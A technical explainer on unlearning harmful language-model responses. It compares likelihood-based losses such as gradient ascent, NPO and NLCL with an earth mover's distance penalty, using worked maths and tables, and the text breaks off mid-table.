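# Distribution-level penalties for unlearning harmful language model outputs

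## What does it mean to unlearn a harmful output?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then on example questions and answers so that it follows instructions. The model also learns some things that are unwanted, and it may produce a harmful response when given a toxic prompt. A toxic prompt is one written to elicit dangerous or abusive text, and a harmful response is one that a classifier or some other judge labels unsafe. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove a behaviour or a piece of knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact.

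The obvious way to unlearn harmful responses is to make particular ones less likely. A distribution-level penalty is broader because it pushes the model's whole probability distribution over the next word away from the distribution that harmful responses exhibit. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) builds such a penalty from the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

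### From tokens to the probability of a response

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model outputs a probability for every token given the text so far, called the next-token distribution. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence whose natural next word is "Berlin". A good model gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still.

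The probabilities come from the last step of the computation. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out, the network ends by converting its internal state into one raw score per token, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. Writing $z_x$ for the logit of token $x$ and $V$ for the vocabulary,

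$$Q(x) = \frac{e^{z_x}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}.$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. So if training lowers the probability of one token, the total probability of the others must rise.

Take a toxic prompt that asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and suppose that only three tokens have any real chance of coming first:

| First token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
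|---|---|---|---|
| "Use" | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| "Take" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| "Sorry" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

To write a response, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $p$ is therefore a product:

$$Q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} Q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

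If "a" has probability 0.5 after "Use", and "pin" has probability 0.4 after "Use a", then "Use a pin" has probability 0.665 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.133. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. Even if every token has probability 0.9, a hundred-token response has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. This is one reason training uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

### Fine-tuning and the usual unlearning objective

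Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that it gives more probability to a set of example responses. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the negative log-likelihood. For one prompt $p$ and an example response $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

$$-\log Q_\theta(y \mid p) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log Q_\theta(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and Lu and colleagues average this quantity over all the example pairs. "Use a pin" contributes −log 0.133, or about 2.02 (logarithms here are natural ones), and a response that the model was certain to give would contribute zero. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update, in contrast to methods that grade a response as a whole: every token of the example text gets its own push upwards.

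Flip the sign and each token gets a push downwards instead. That is gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning loss, and negative preference optimization (NPO) is a tamer relative of it. Pushing down with nothing to hold the model in place tends to wreck its other abilities, so unlearning objectives usually have two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

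*SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), gives this as the standard form. Training computes the first term on a forget set, here mostly harmful responses, and the second on a retain set of ordinary examples. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between forgetting and stability.

Lu and colleagues attach $\lambda$ to the penalty on harmful responses and leave the other term unweighted, which is only a difference in notation. More substantively, they start from a base model, which has not yet learnt to follow instructions, and their other term is plain supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The word "retain" describes only part of what those examples do, since they teach a skill as well as protect one.

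The choice of retain set affects how well unlearning works. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) trained models away from harmful answers. They noticed that if the harmful examples are questions with answers and the ordinary ones are, say, passages from books, the model can learn to switch behaviour based on the prompt's format alone. To avoid this, they gave both sets the same format. Ren and colleagues report something similar from work on forgetting facts, where retain examples protect the model better when they share the sentence structure of the forgotten ones. When a phrase like "Who is the author of" appears in both sets, the retain term repairs some of the damage that the forget term does to the model's handling of that phrase.

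### Three aims under one name

What counts as success depends on what someone wants gone, and the word "unlearning" covers at least three different wants.

Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training data. When someone invokes a privacy law or a copyright, the developer has to produce a model that behaves as though it had never trained on certain documents. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define the standard in *Position*: given training data $D$ and a forget set $F \subset D$, the unlearned model should be approximately indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Retraining a large model is usually far too expensive, but the retrained model still defines the correct result.

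Removing knowledge is a different goal, because it concerns what a model can do with a subject, wherever the model learnt about it. A list of documents therefore can't define the target. The WMDP benchmark, for example, consists of questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, and a method scores well if the model's accuracy on them drops.

Suppressing a behaviour concerns only what the model writes when prompted. Penalties on harmful responses mostly have this third aim.

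The aims of unlearning are easy to confuse, and results for one do not carry over to another. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and still end up with a model that draws something like him, because generative models generalise beyond their data. Similarly, a model could assemble a harmful answer from harmless sources even after the harmful sources are removed. Conversely, a model may decline to explain a chemical synthesis and still retain all the knowledge needed to explain it.

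There is also some experimental evidence that knowledge and behaviour need different losses. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their objective for hazardous knowledge reduced toxic language by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%. This compares only two objectives, so another knowledge objective might still reduce toxic language. "Toxicity" here also means abusive language, whereas many harmful responses are instructions for doing something dangerous, which involve both behaviour and knowledge.

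Yoon and colleagues prefer not to call behaviour suppression unlearning. They argue that a policy, not a dataset, defines what is "harmful". For example, the training data can't settle whether a model should withhold only step-by-step weapon instructions or the broadly relevant chemistry too. They concede that keeping content away from users is often all that a deployment needs, and they would accept a qualified term such as "behavior unlearning" as long as the evidence matches the claim. That condition seems fair, because a low rate of harmful responses is evidence about outputs on the prompts that someone tried, and only weak evidence about what remains in the weights.

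Even methods designed to delete knowledge often only suppress it. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that used questions about invented authors, some of which the model had to forget, some of which it had to keep, and some of which it had never seen. If the forgetting had worked, the model's internal representations of the forgotten questions would have resembled those of the unseen ones. But the kept and unseen questions stayed close together while the forgotten ones moved into a separate cluster, so the model still distinguished them. This is a failure of deletion, but it is acceptable to someone who only wants harmful responses to stop, provided they don't return.

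Since the target is a behaviour, the harmful responses in the forget set need not come from the training data. Yao and colleagues state that their examples represent the general concept of harmfulness, and that neither the prompts nor the responses have to come from the original corpus, or even from the model being unlearned. Lu and colleagues do take their responses from the model. They fine-tune it on ordinary instructions, give it toxic prompts and keep the responses that a moderation tool flags.

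With no documents to leave out of training, there is no retrained model to compare against, so success has to mean that harmful responses also disappear on prompts outside the forget set. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) identifies this as a central difficulty for methods that start from a list of things to forget, because nobody can list every paraphrase and every trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Its method instead specifies what to keep and makes the model forget everything else. Most work still uses a list of things to forget, so the contents of that list matter a lot. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to stop models reproducing songs and books, and found that the choice of examples determines both what a model can unlearn and what else gets damaged. Harmful responses are less clearly defined than a song, so there is little reason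 to expect the choice to matter less for them.

### Staying close to the original model

The retain term can be ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples. The common alternative measures how far the model has drifted from its former self, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x \in V} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

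It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a harmless prompt asks for a hot drink, and the original model splits its probability evenly, 0.5 for "tea" and 0.5 for "coffee". After some unlearning the figures are 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence from the original to the updated model is

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61.$$

Nearly all of the penalty comes from "coffee", which the original model used half the time and the updated model almost never uses. Swapping the two distributions lowers the penalty to about 0.64, so their order matters.

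When the KL divergence is used as a retain term, training runs an ordinary text through both the current model and a frozen copy of the original, compares their next-token distributions at each token of the response, and adds up the divergences. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples did not preserve performance well and that the KL term worked best. A likely reason is that fine-tuning directly rewards only the tokens that occur in the example, while the KL term constrains the whole distribution. They put the original model first, as in the calculation above, which forces the updated model to keep giving probability to every token that the original considered plausible. Ren and colleagues write the term with the updated model first. With the tea-and-coffee figures, that version's penalty for losing "coffee" would be well under half as large.

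### One response or the whole distribution

The KL retain term compares distributions on harmless text to keep them close together. A forget term could also compare distributions, with the aim of driving them apart.

Suppose that, in the lock example, the forget set contains "Use a pin" and training cuts the probability of "Use" from 0.665 to 0.065. The lost 0.6 might move to "Sorry", which would rise to 0.69 and usually open a refusal, or to "Take", which would rise to 0.845 and lead straight into "Take a pin". A likelihood-based loss depends only on the probability of the recorded response, so it has the same value in both cases if "a" and "pin" keep their probabilities, even though the second model is no safer than the original.

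A distribution-level penalty measures how far the model's whole next-token distribution is from the harmful one, so it can separate the two cases, but only with a suitable distance. The data record a single harmful token at each position, so in practice the harmful distribution puts all its weight on "Use". The KL divergence from that distribution to the model's then reduces to −log Q("Use"), which is a likelihood again and does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens. To prefer "Sorry" over "Take", the penalty needs a distance that places "Take" close to "Use" and "Sorry" far from it.

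## How do likelihood-based losses push harmful responses down, and where do they fail?

Gradient ascent, unlikelihood training, NPO and NLCL are losses that use only the recorded harmful response. Their formulas look different, but at any one position in the response, their gradients with respect to the logits point in the same direction. They differ in how large the gradient is and when it fades.

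### Gradient ascent has no floor

For a toxic prompt $p$ and a recorded harmful response $y$ of $T$ tokens, gradient ascent minimises the log-likelihood that supervised fine-tuning would raise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \log Q_\theta(y \mid p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the probability of the recorded token at position $t$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The derivatives with respect to the logits at that position are

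$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}}{\partial z_{y_t}} = 1 - q_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}}{\partial z_x} = -Q(x) \;\text{ for every other token } x.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the recorded token's logit at a rate of $1 - q_t$ and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability.

In the lock example, "Use" starts with a probability of 0.665, and the loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.335. When its probability has dropped to 0.01, the push has grown to 0.99, even though there is almost no probability left to remove. The logarithm of a probability also has no lowest value, so the loss can keep falling without limit.

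Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame this for what they call catastrophic collapse. For a simple softmax classifier, they show that an example the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient of constant size, so the model can drift from its starting point at a steady speed for as long as training runs. They also ran gradient ascent by itself on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, which tests forgetting facts rather than harmful responses. The model briefly came closer to one that had never seen the forgotten authors, then overshot. Its general usefulness dropped quickly to zero, and it wrote gibberish.

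An early test on harmful responses comes from Yao and colleagues. Their forget set consisted of harmful question-and-answer pairs from a public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and their ordinary examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. They combined gradient ascent with the KL retain term. In a second version they added a "mismatch" term, which trains the model to answer toxic prompts with random, unrelated responses. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on book text. A moderation model then labelled the responses to 200 toxic prompts that the training had not used:

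| Model | Original | Book text only | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent + mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 34.5% | 3%* | 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 16% | 4%* | 4%* |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 52.5% | 1% | 3%* |

The harmful rates are low, even on new prompts, but overall the responses to toxic prompts were mostly whitespace or nonsense. Asterisks mark models whose fluency score Yao and colleagues declared meaningless because a single character made up over 80% of the output.

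Yao and colleagues openly accept this. Their forget set contains only examples of what not to write, so they regard harmless nonsense as the best available result. They also argue that a developer with little money should stop the harmful answers first and worry about polite refusals later, since one bad answer can lose a user's trust. Those priorities are reasonable, but they make the harmful rate hard to interpret, because a classifier that looks for harmful content counts a blank page as harmless. A rate of 3% could mean that the model avoids harmful content or that it has broken down on this kind of prompt, and the asterisks suggest the latter.

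In their run with gradient ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, the recorded responses became very unlikely well before harmful responses in general did, which is a more worrying result for likelihood-based losses as a class. The loss on the recorded responses rose above 60 within about 200 batches, but the model stopped giving harmful answers only after about 1,000. By then it was also writing nonsense in reply to ordinary questions.

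### Losses that fade as they succeed

One remedy for the missing floor is older than the current work on unlearning. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) dealt with models that repeat themselves. As *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) sets out the method, at each position it takes a set of unwanted tokens, such as those that have already appeared in the text, and adds a penalty of $-\log(1 - Q(c))$ for each unwanted token $c$. Applied to a recorded harmful response, with the recorded token as the only unwanted one at each position, this becomes

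$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1 - q_t).$$

The penalty has a minimum of zero, reached when $q_t$ is zero. Its derivative with respect to the recorded token's logit is $q_t$, so the loss pushes down hardest on the tokens the model is most likely to write and has little effect on the others, the reverse of gradient ascent. A token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.9, compared with 0.1 under gradient ascent, and a token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.01.

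NPO gets a similar effect by a different route. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen reference copy. Zhang and colleagues had only rejected responses, so they dropped the preferred one from the formula. For a single example this leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{Q_\theta(y \mid p)}{Q_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)},$$

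where $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The ratio $r$ starts at 1, since the model and its frozen copy are then identical, and shrinks as training makes the response less likely. The loss can't fall below zero.

Differentiating with the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}} \, \nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y \mid p).$$

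The second factor is the gradient used in gradient ascent. NPO only multiplies it by a weight, which equals 1 at the start of training and approaches 0 as $r$ does. If training has halved the probability of each token in a 50-token response, then $r$ is $2^{-50}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is about 0.06, so the example now contributes little to training. With a much smaller $\beta$ the weight would still be close to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO reduces to gradient ascent as $\beta$ goes to zero.

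The fading weight helps. Zhang and colleagues show that, in their theoretical setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, they report the first reasonable results for forgetting half or more of the authors, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. These results again concern facts, but the argument about the weight relies only on calculus and applies equally to harmful responses.

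The other losses fit the same pattern. Each gradient is that of gradient ascent times a weight:

| Loss | Formula for one response | Weight on the gradient-ascent update |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $\log Q$ | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | $-\sum_t \log(1 - q_t)$ | $q_t/(1 - q_t)$, separately at each token |
| NPO | $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$ | $2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$ |
| NLCL | $-\log(1 - Q)$ | $Q/(1 - Q)$ |

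### NLCL, and the trouble with long responses

NLCL, the likelihood-based loss that Lu and colleagues built as an alternative to their earth mover's distance penalty, is based on ORPO, another method for pairs of responses. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) used ordinary fine-tuning to train a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses, and found that the probability of the rejected responses also rose. This happened because fine-tuning had taught the model to write in the style of a dialogue, and the rejected responses are also dialogue. To address this, they added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss, citing unlikelihood training as a precedent.

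Their penalty uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid p)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid p)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid p) = \frac{Q(y \mid p)}{1 - Q(y \mid p)}.$$

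Lu and colleagues have a harmful response and no good one to set against it, so they put the odds of the missing response at 1. What remains simplifies in a few steps:

$$-\log \sigma(-\log \text{odds}(y_l \mid p)) = \log(1 + \text{odds}(y_l \mid p)) = \log \frac{1}{1 - Q(y_l \mid p)} = -\log(1 - Q(y_l \mid p)).$$

This is the unlikelihood penalty applied to a whole response instead of one token. Replacing ORPO's preferred response with a constant removes the training signal for where probability should go.

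There is also a difficulty with the value of $Q$. If it is the plain product of the token probabilities, then for 50 tokens at 0.5 each,

$$Q = 0.5^{50} \approx 9 \times 10^{-16}.$$

The weight $Q/(1 - Q)$ is then also about $9 \times 10^{-16}$, so the loss has practically no effect on a response that the model could easily write. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1 - Q$ rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to 0. NPO avoids this problem at the start of training because it uses the ratio of the model's probability to the frozen copy's, which is then 1 for a response of any length. Unlikelihood training avoids it by penalizing each token separately.

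ORPO avoids it by averaging. Hong and colleagues define the log-probability of a response as the mean over its tokens,

$$\log P(y \mid p) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_t,$$

and compute the odds from $P$. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares preference methods in a common framework, singles this out as a notable feature of ORPO and describes it as a form of length regularisation. In the example, $P$ is 0.5 and the weight $P/(1 - P)$ is 1. Each token receives a fiftieth of that, and its logit feels a push of 0.01. Without the averaging, the push would be about $4 \times 10^{-16}$.

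Lu and colleagues don't say which version they used. They restate ORPO's odds with $Q$ in place of $P$ and do not mention the averaging, and elsewhere in their paper $Q$ stands for ordinary conditional probabilities. Read literally, NLCL is the version that hardly works. But NLCL made their models much safer in tests, and the literal version probably could not have. The largest penalty weight in their appendix is 55, which would raise that push only to about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, while ordinary fine-tuning in the same batches supplies gradients of normal size. The literal loss could affect only very short responses, or ones the model was nearly certain to give. So their code most likely averages over tokens, or does something equivalent. This matters for anyone reproducing the comparison between the two penalties, because almost any competitor would look good against a literal implementation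 of NLCL.

### Where the removed probability goes

Fading weights and averaging change how strongly a loss pushes harmful responses down, but not where the removed probability goes, because a weight only rescales the same update.

Suppose first that training lowers the logit of the recorded token and leaves the others alone. The exponentials of the other logits don't change, so their tokens keep the same ratios to one another. If the recorded token falls from $q$ to $q'$, every other token $x$ goes to

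$$Q'(x) = Q(x) \, \frac{1 - q'}{1 - q}.$$

In the lock example, "Use" might fall from 0.665 to 0.065. The other probabilities then all grow by the same factor, 2.79, which takes "Take" from 0.245 to 0.684 and "Sorry" from 0.090 to 0.251. Most of the probability removed from "Use" therefore goes to the second most likely word. After a toxic prompt, that word will often be another way of saying the same thing, because whatever made the first wording likely usually makes its near-synonyms likely too.

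The actual gradient is worse than this, because it also raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. The favourite among the survivors therefore pulls away from the rest. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent on the logits for "Use" gives:

| Steps | "Use" | "Take" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.352 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.351 | 0.521 | 0.129 |
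| 3 | 0.152 | 0.727 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.881 | 0.081 |

After four steps, the probability of "Use" is close to zero, the probability of "Take" is 0.88, and "Sorry" is less likely than it was before unlearning began. The other three losses would shift the probabilities in roughly the same way, but at different speeds, and would stop at some point along the way.

Yao and colleagues imagine a prompt about hurting people for which "Gun", "Poison" and "Fire" are all likely first tokens, and argue that moving against the gradient on harmful tokens is almost guaranteed to avoid harmful answers. That holds if the forget set covers all three, but if it contains only "Gun", lowering its probability favours "Poison" and "Fire", by the arithmetic above.

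The arithmetic treats logits as if training could set each one separately, but a real model computes them all from shared weights. An update that lowers "Use" may also lower tokens that the model represents in a similar way, perhaps including "Take", which would be welcome. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyses how a training step on one example influences the model's output on another, and similarity between the two is one of three factors in that analysis. Ren also names a "squeezing effect", a counterintuitive result of badly applied gradient ascent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, summarise the published account of this effect as probability moving from the suppressed response to alternatives that the model already gives high probability. These two tendencies oppose each other, and calculus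 on three tokens can't show which is stronger in a large model.

Wang and colleagues add evidence from whole training runs. They trained two small Llama models with NPO to forget facts about invented authors, and recorded the final models' answers to held-out questions. At each saved checkpoint, they estimated whether the next NPO update would make those answers more likely, and found that it would every time. NPO's loss doesn't specify replacement answers, but its updates steadily moved the models towards particular ones.

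They warn against applying this to losses that lower the likelihood of some responses while raising that of others. In DPO, lowering the likelihood of dispreferred responses had no clear effect of this kind on prompts like those in the training data, where the preferred responses mostly guided the model's outputs. The warning also applies to Lu and colleagues' setting, since they run ordinary fine-tuning alongside the penalty. But their ordinary fine-tuning examples contain no good answers to toxic prompts, so any influence on the model's responses to those prompts must be indirect.

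*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct look at how unlearning redistributes probability, which it calls the "probability seesaw effect". It compares the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning, using private and fictitious facts rather than harmful responses. The original Llama 2 7B had several strong candidates. After NPO, the former second choice became the first, which could itself reveal sensitive information. Gradient ascent went further, suppressing one leading token after another until the probability lay on more or less random ones. The smaller Gemma 2 2B started with a single dominant candidate, and after unlearning the probability was spread fairly evenly over random tokens.

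These outcomes correspond to the two ways likelihood-based losses fail. If training stops early, the model produces a close alternative to the harmful response. If training continues until the alternatives are also suppressed, the model has no sensible continuation left, which is why Yao and colleagues' models printed whitespace.

Xu and colleagues also measured what this does to the text. Three volunteers rated answers to questions about the forgotten facts from 1 to 5. The last row is their own method, which fine-tunes the model on vague but relevant replacement answers instead of pushing anything down:

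| Method | Forgetting | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 4.94 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| NPO | 4.82 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| ReLearn | 4.30 | 4.72 | 4.90 |

NPO barely beats gradient ascent here, which is surprising given its fading weight. The retain term seems to explain part of this. The NPO model in this table used ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set and a technique that selects which weights to update. When Xu and colleagues gave plain NPO a KL retain term instead, GPT-4o rated its fluency on the forgotten questions at 4.65 out of 5, close to the original model's 4.90. But it also forgot less (82% of the facts by their measure, against 99% for plain NPO with ordinary fine-tuning). NPO can therefore avoid producing nonsense, and a good share of the nonsense depends on the choice of retain term.

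Almost none of this shows up on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. The gradient-ascent and NPO models in the table scored within one percentage point of the original model.

ReLearn scores better because it trains the model on replacement answers. For harmful responses, these would be safe answers to toxic prompts, which someone has to write or another model has to generate. ReLearn used a large model, DeepSeek-V3, to generate its answers. Yao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both set out to avoid the expense of producing such answers, so their losses have to determine what the model should say instead.

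Lu and colleagues object that NLCL treats all tokens outside the harmful response as equally important, even those that mean the same as the harmful ones. This is true of the loss's value, but its gradient favours alternatives to which the model already assigns high probability. After a toxic prompt, those are often the ones that most need to be suppressed.

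## How does an earth mover's distance penalty work?

When a penalty lowers the probability of a harmful token, it needs a measure of token similarity to avoid shifting that probability to near-synonyms. Lu and colleagues base this measure on the model's token embeddings and build it into the earth mover's distance (EMD).

### Moving probability at a cost

Suppose that a toxic prompt asks how to get money quickly, that the recorded harmful response begins with "steal", and that the model gives four tokens a real chance of coming first: "steal" (0.6), "rob" (0.2), "sorry" (0.15) and "tree" (0.05). The harmful distribution $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$ are two ways of piling one unit of probability on these tokens. A transport plan $\gamma$ lists how much probability to carry from each token $x$ to each token $y$, and a cost $d(x, y)$ sets the price of carrying one unit. The EMD is the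 price of the cheapest plan:

$$\text{EMD}(P, Q; d) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{x \in V}\sum_{y \in V} \gamma(x, y)\, d(x, y),$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{y} \gamma(x, y) = P(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{x} \gamma(x, y) = Q(y).$$

The constraints require all the probability $P$ has at $x$ to go somewhere (it may stay at $x$, which adds nothing to the total) and exactly $Q(y)$ to arrive at $y$. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, but it is large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $\gamma$ has about a billion entries, and training would have to solve the problem again at every position of every harmful response.

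The cost comes from the embeddings, the vectors by which a model represents its tokens. Lu and colleagues scale each embedding to length 1 and write the result as $\hat e_x$. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cost is one minus that cosine:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - \hat e_x \cdot \hat e_y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat e_x - \hat e_y\|^2.$$

The cost of moving a unit of probability between two tokens is 0 if their vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two, with "steal" at 0 degrees, "rob" at 37, "sorry" at 84 and "tree" at 90. The cost of moving a unit of probability from "steal" is 0.201 to "rob", 0.895 to "sorry" and 1 to "tree".

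### With one harmful token there is only one plan

Each position has only one recorded token, $y^*$, so Lu and colleagues put all of $P$ on that token, which makes $P$ a "one-hot" distribution. They take this step from *EMO* (Ren, Wu and Zhu, 2023), which uses the EMD in the opposite direction, to pull a model towards human text.

The one-hot assumption does more than fill a gap in the data. It removes the optimisation problem altogether, a consequence that Lu and colleagues don't draw. If all the probability starts at $y^*$, there is nothing to decide: $Q(y)$ has to travel from $y^*$ to each token $y$, and no other plan satisfies the constraints. Write $e^*$ for the scaled embedding of the harmful token and $m = \sum_y Q(y)\,\hat e_y$ for the model's mean embedding, the average of all the token vectors weighted by their probabilities. Then

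$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{y} Q(y)\,(1 - e^* \cdot \hat e_y) = 1 - e^* \cdot m.$$

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.201 + 0.15 × 0.895 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.225.

In *EMO*, Ren and colleagues present the same formula as an upper bound. They derive it from a simple plan that spreads each token's probability in the proportions given by the other distribution. The formula is only a bound in general because another plan may move the probability a shorter total distance. When $P$ is one-hot, the simple plan is the only plan, so the bound is exact.

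Computing the exact EMD between two arbitrary distributions can take a lot of computation, and Lu and colleagues rule it out for this reason. When $P$ is one-hot, however, it takes one weighted average and one dot product.

### The lower bound in the loss

Since the aim is to make the EMD large, Lu and colleagues look for a quantity that is never above it. Pushing up such a lower bound guarantees a minimum for the EMD itself. Their Proposition 1 states that, for any two distributions over the vocabulary,

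$$\text{EMD}(P, Q; d) \ge \frac{1}{2|V|^2}\,\Big\|\sum_{w} P(w)\,\hat e_w - \sum_{w} Q(w)\,\hat e_w\Big\|^2.$$

The proof starts from the EMD under the best plan $\gamma$, which is half the sum of $\gamma(x,y)\,\|\hat e_x - \hat e_y\|^2$. No entry of $\gamma$ exceeds 1, so replacing $\gamma$ with $\gamma^2$ cannot increase the sum, and it lets $\gamma$ move inside the norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $n$ times the sum of the squared lengths of $n$ vectors is at least the squared length of their sum. Here $n$ is the number of token pairs, $|V|^2$, which gives the $|V|^2$ in the bound.

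For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this bound is very weak. The squared norm can't exceed 4, so the proposition never guarantees an EMD above about two billionths.

A shorter argument, which is not in their paper, gives a much better constant. The entries of $\gamma$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so the EMD is half of an average squared distance. By Jensen's inequality, an average of squared lengths is at least the squared length of the average:

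$$\text{EMD} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_\gamma \|\hat e_x - \hat e_y\|^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, \big\|\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat e_x - \hat e_y]\big\|^2 = \tfrac12\,\Big\|\sum_{w} P(w)\,\hat e_w - \sum_{w} Q(w)\,\hat e_w\Big\|^2.$$

The constant is now 1/2 for any vocabulary size. In the four-token example, with an EMD of 0.225, Jensen's inequality guarantees 0.076 and Proposition 1 guarantees 0.005. The improvement wouldn't change the training, because Lu and colleagues drop the constant and let the penalty weight absorb it, but it justifies that choice better than their proof does.

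What remains is the squared distance between the harmful token's embedding and the model's mean embedding. For $N$ harmful responses, where response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EMD}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \|e^*_{i,t} - m_{i,t}\|^2.$$

Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss pushes the two vectors apart. At position $t$ the model is conditioned on the prompt and the recorded harmful tokens up to that point, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Most terms in the sum therefore concern how to continue a harmful response, and only one concerns how to begin.

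The surrogate $\|e^* - m\|^2$ is not just a rescaled EMD. Expanding the square gives

$$\|e^* - m\|^2 = 2\,\text{EMD} - (1 - \|m\|^2).$$

The term in brackets measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens with different embeddings, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. So training on the surrogate raises the EMD and also rewards the model for concentrating its probability. This reward is a by-product of the bound and is unrelated to harm.

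### Where the removed probability goes

The gradients show what each version does to individual tokens. For the exact EMD, the push on the logit of token $k$ is

$$Q(k)\,\big(d(y^*, k) - \text{EMD}\big).$$

The EMD is the average cost under the model's distribution, so a token's logit rises if the token is further from the harmful one than average and falls if it is closer. For the surrogate, the push is

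$$2\,Q(k)\,(m - e^*)\cdot(\hat e_k - m).$$

The table compares both formulas with gradient ascent and the token-level unlikelihood penalty $-\log(1 - q)$ on the example. A positive number means training raises the logit.

| Token | Probability | Cost from "steal" | Gradient ascent | $-\log(1-q)$ | Exact EMD | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "steal" | 0.60 | 0 | −0.400 | −0.600 | −0.135 | −0.183 |
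| "rob" | 0.20 | 0.201 | +0.200 | +0.300 | −0.005 | +0.034 |
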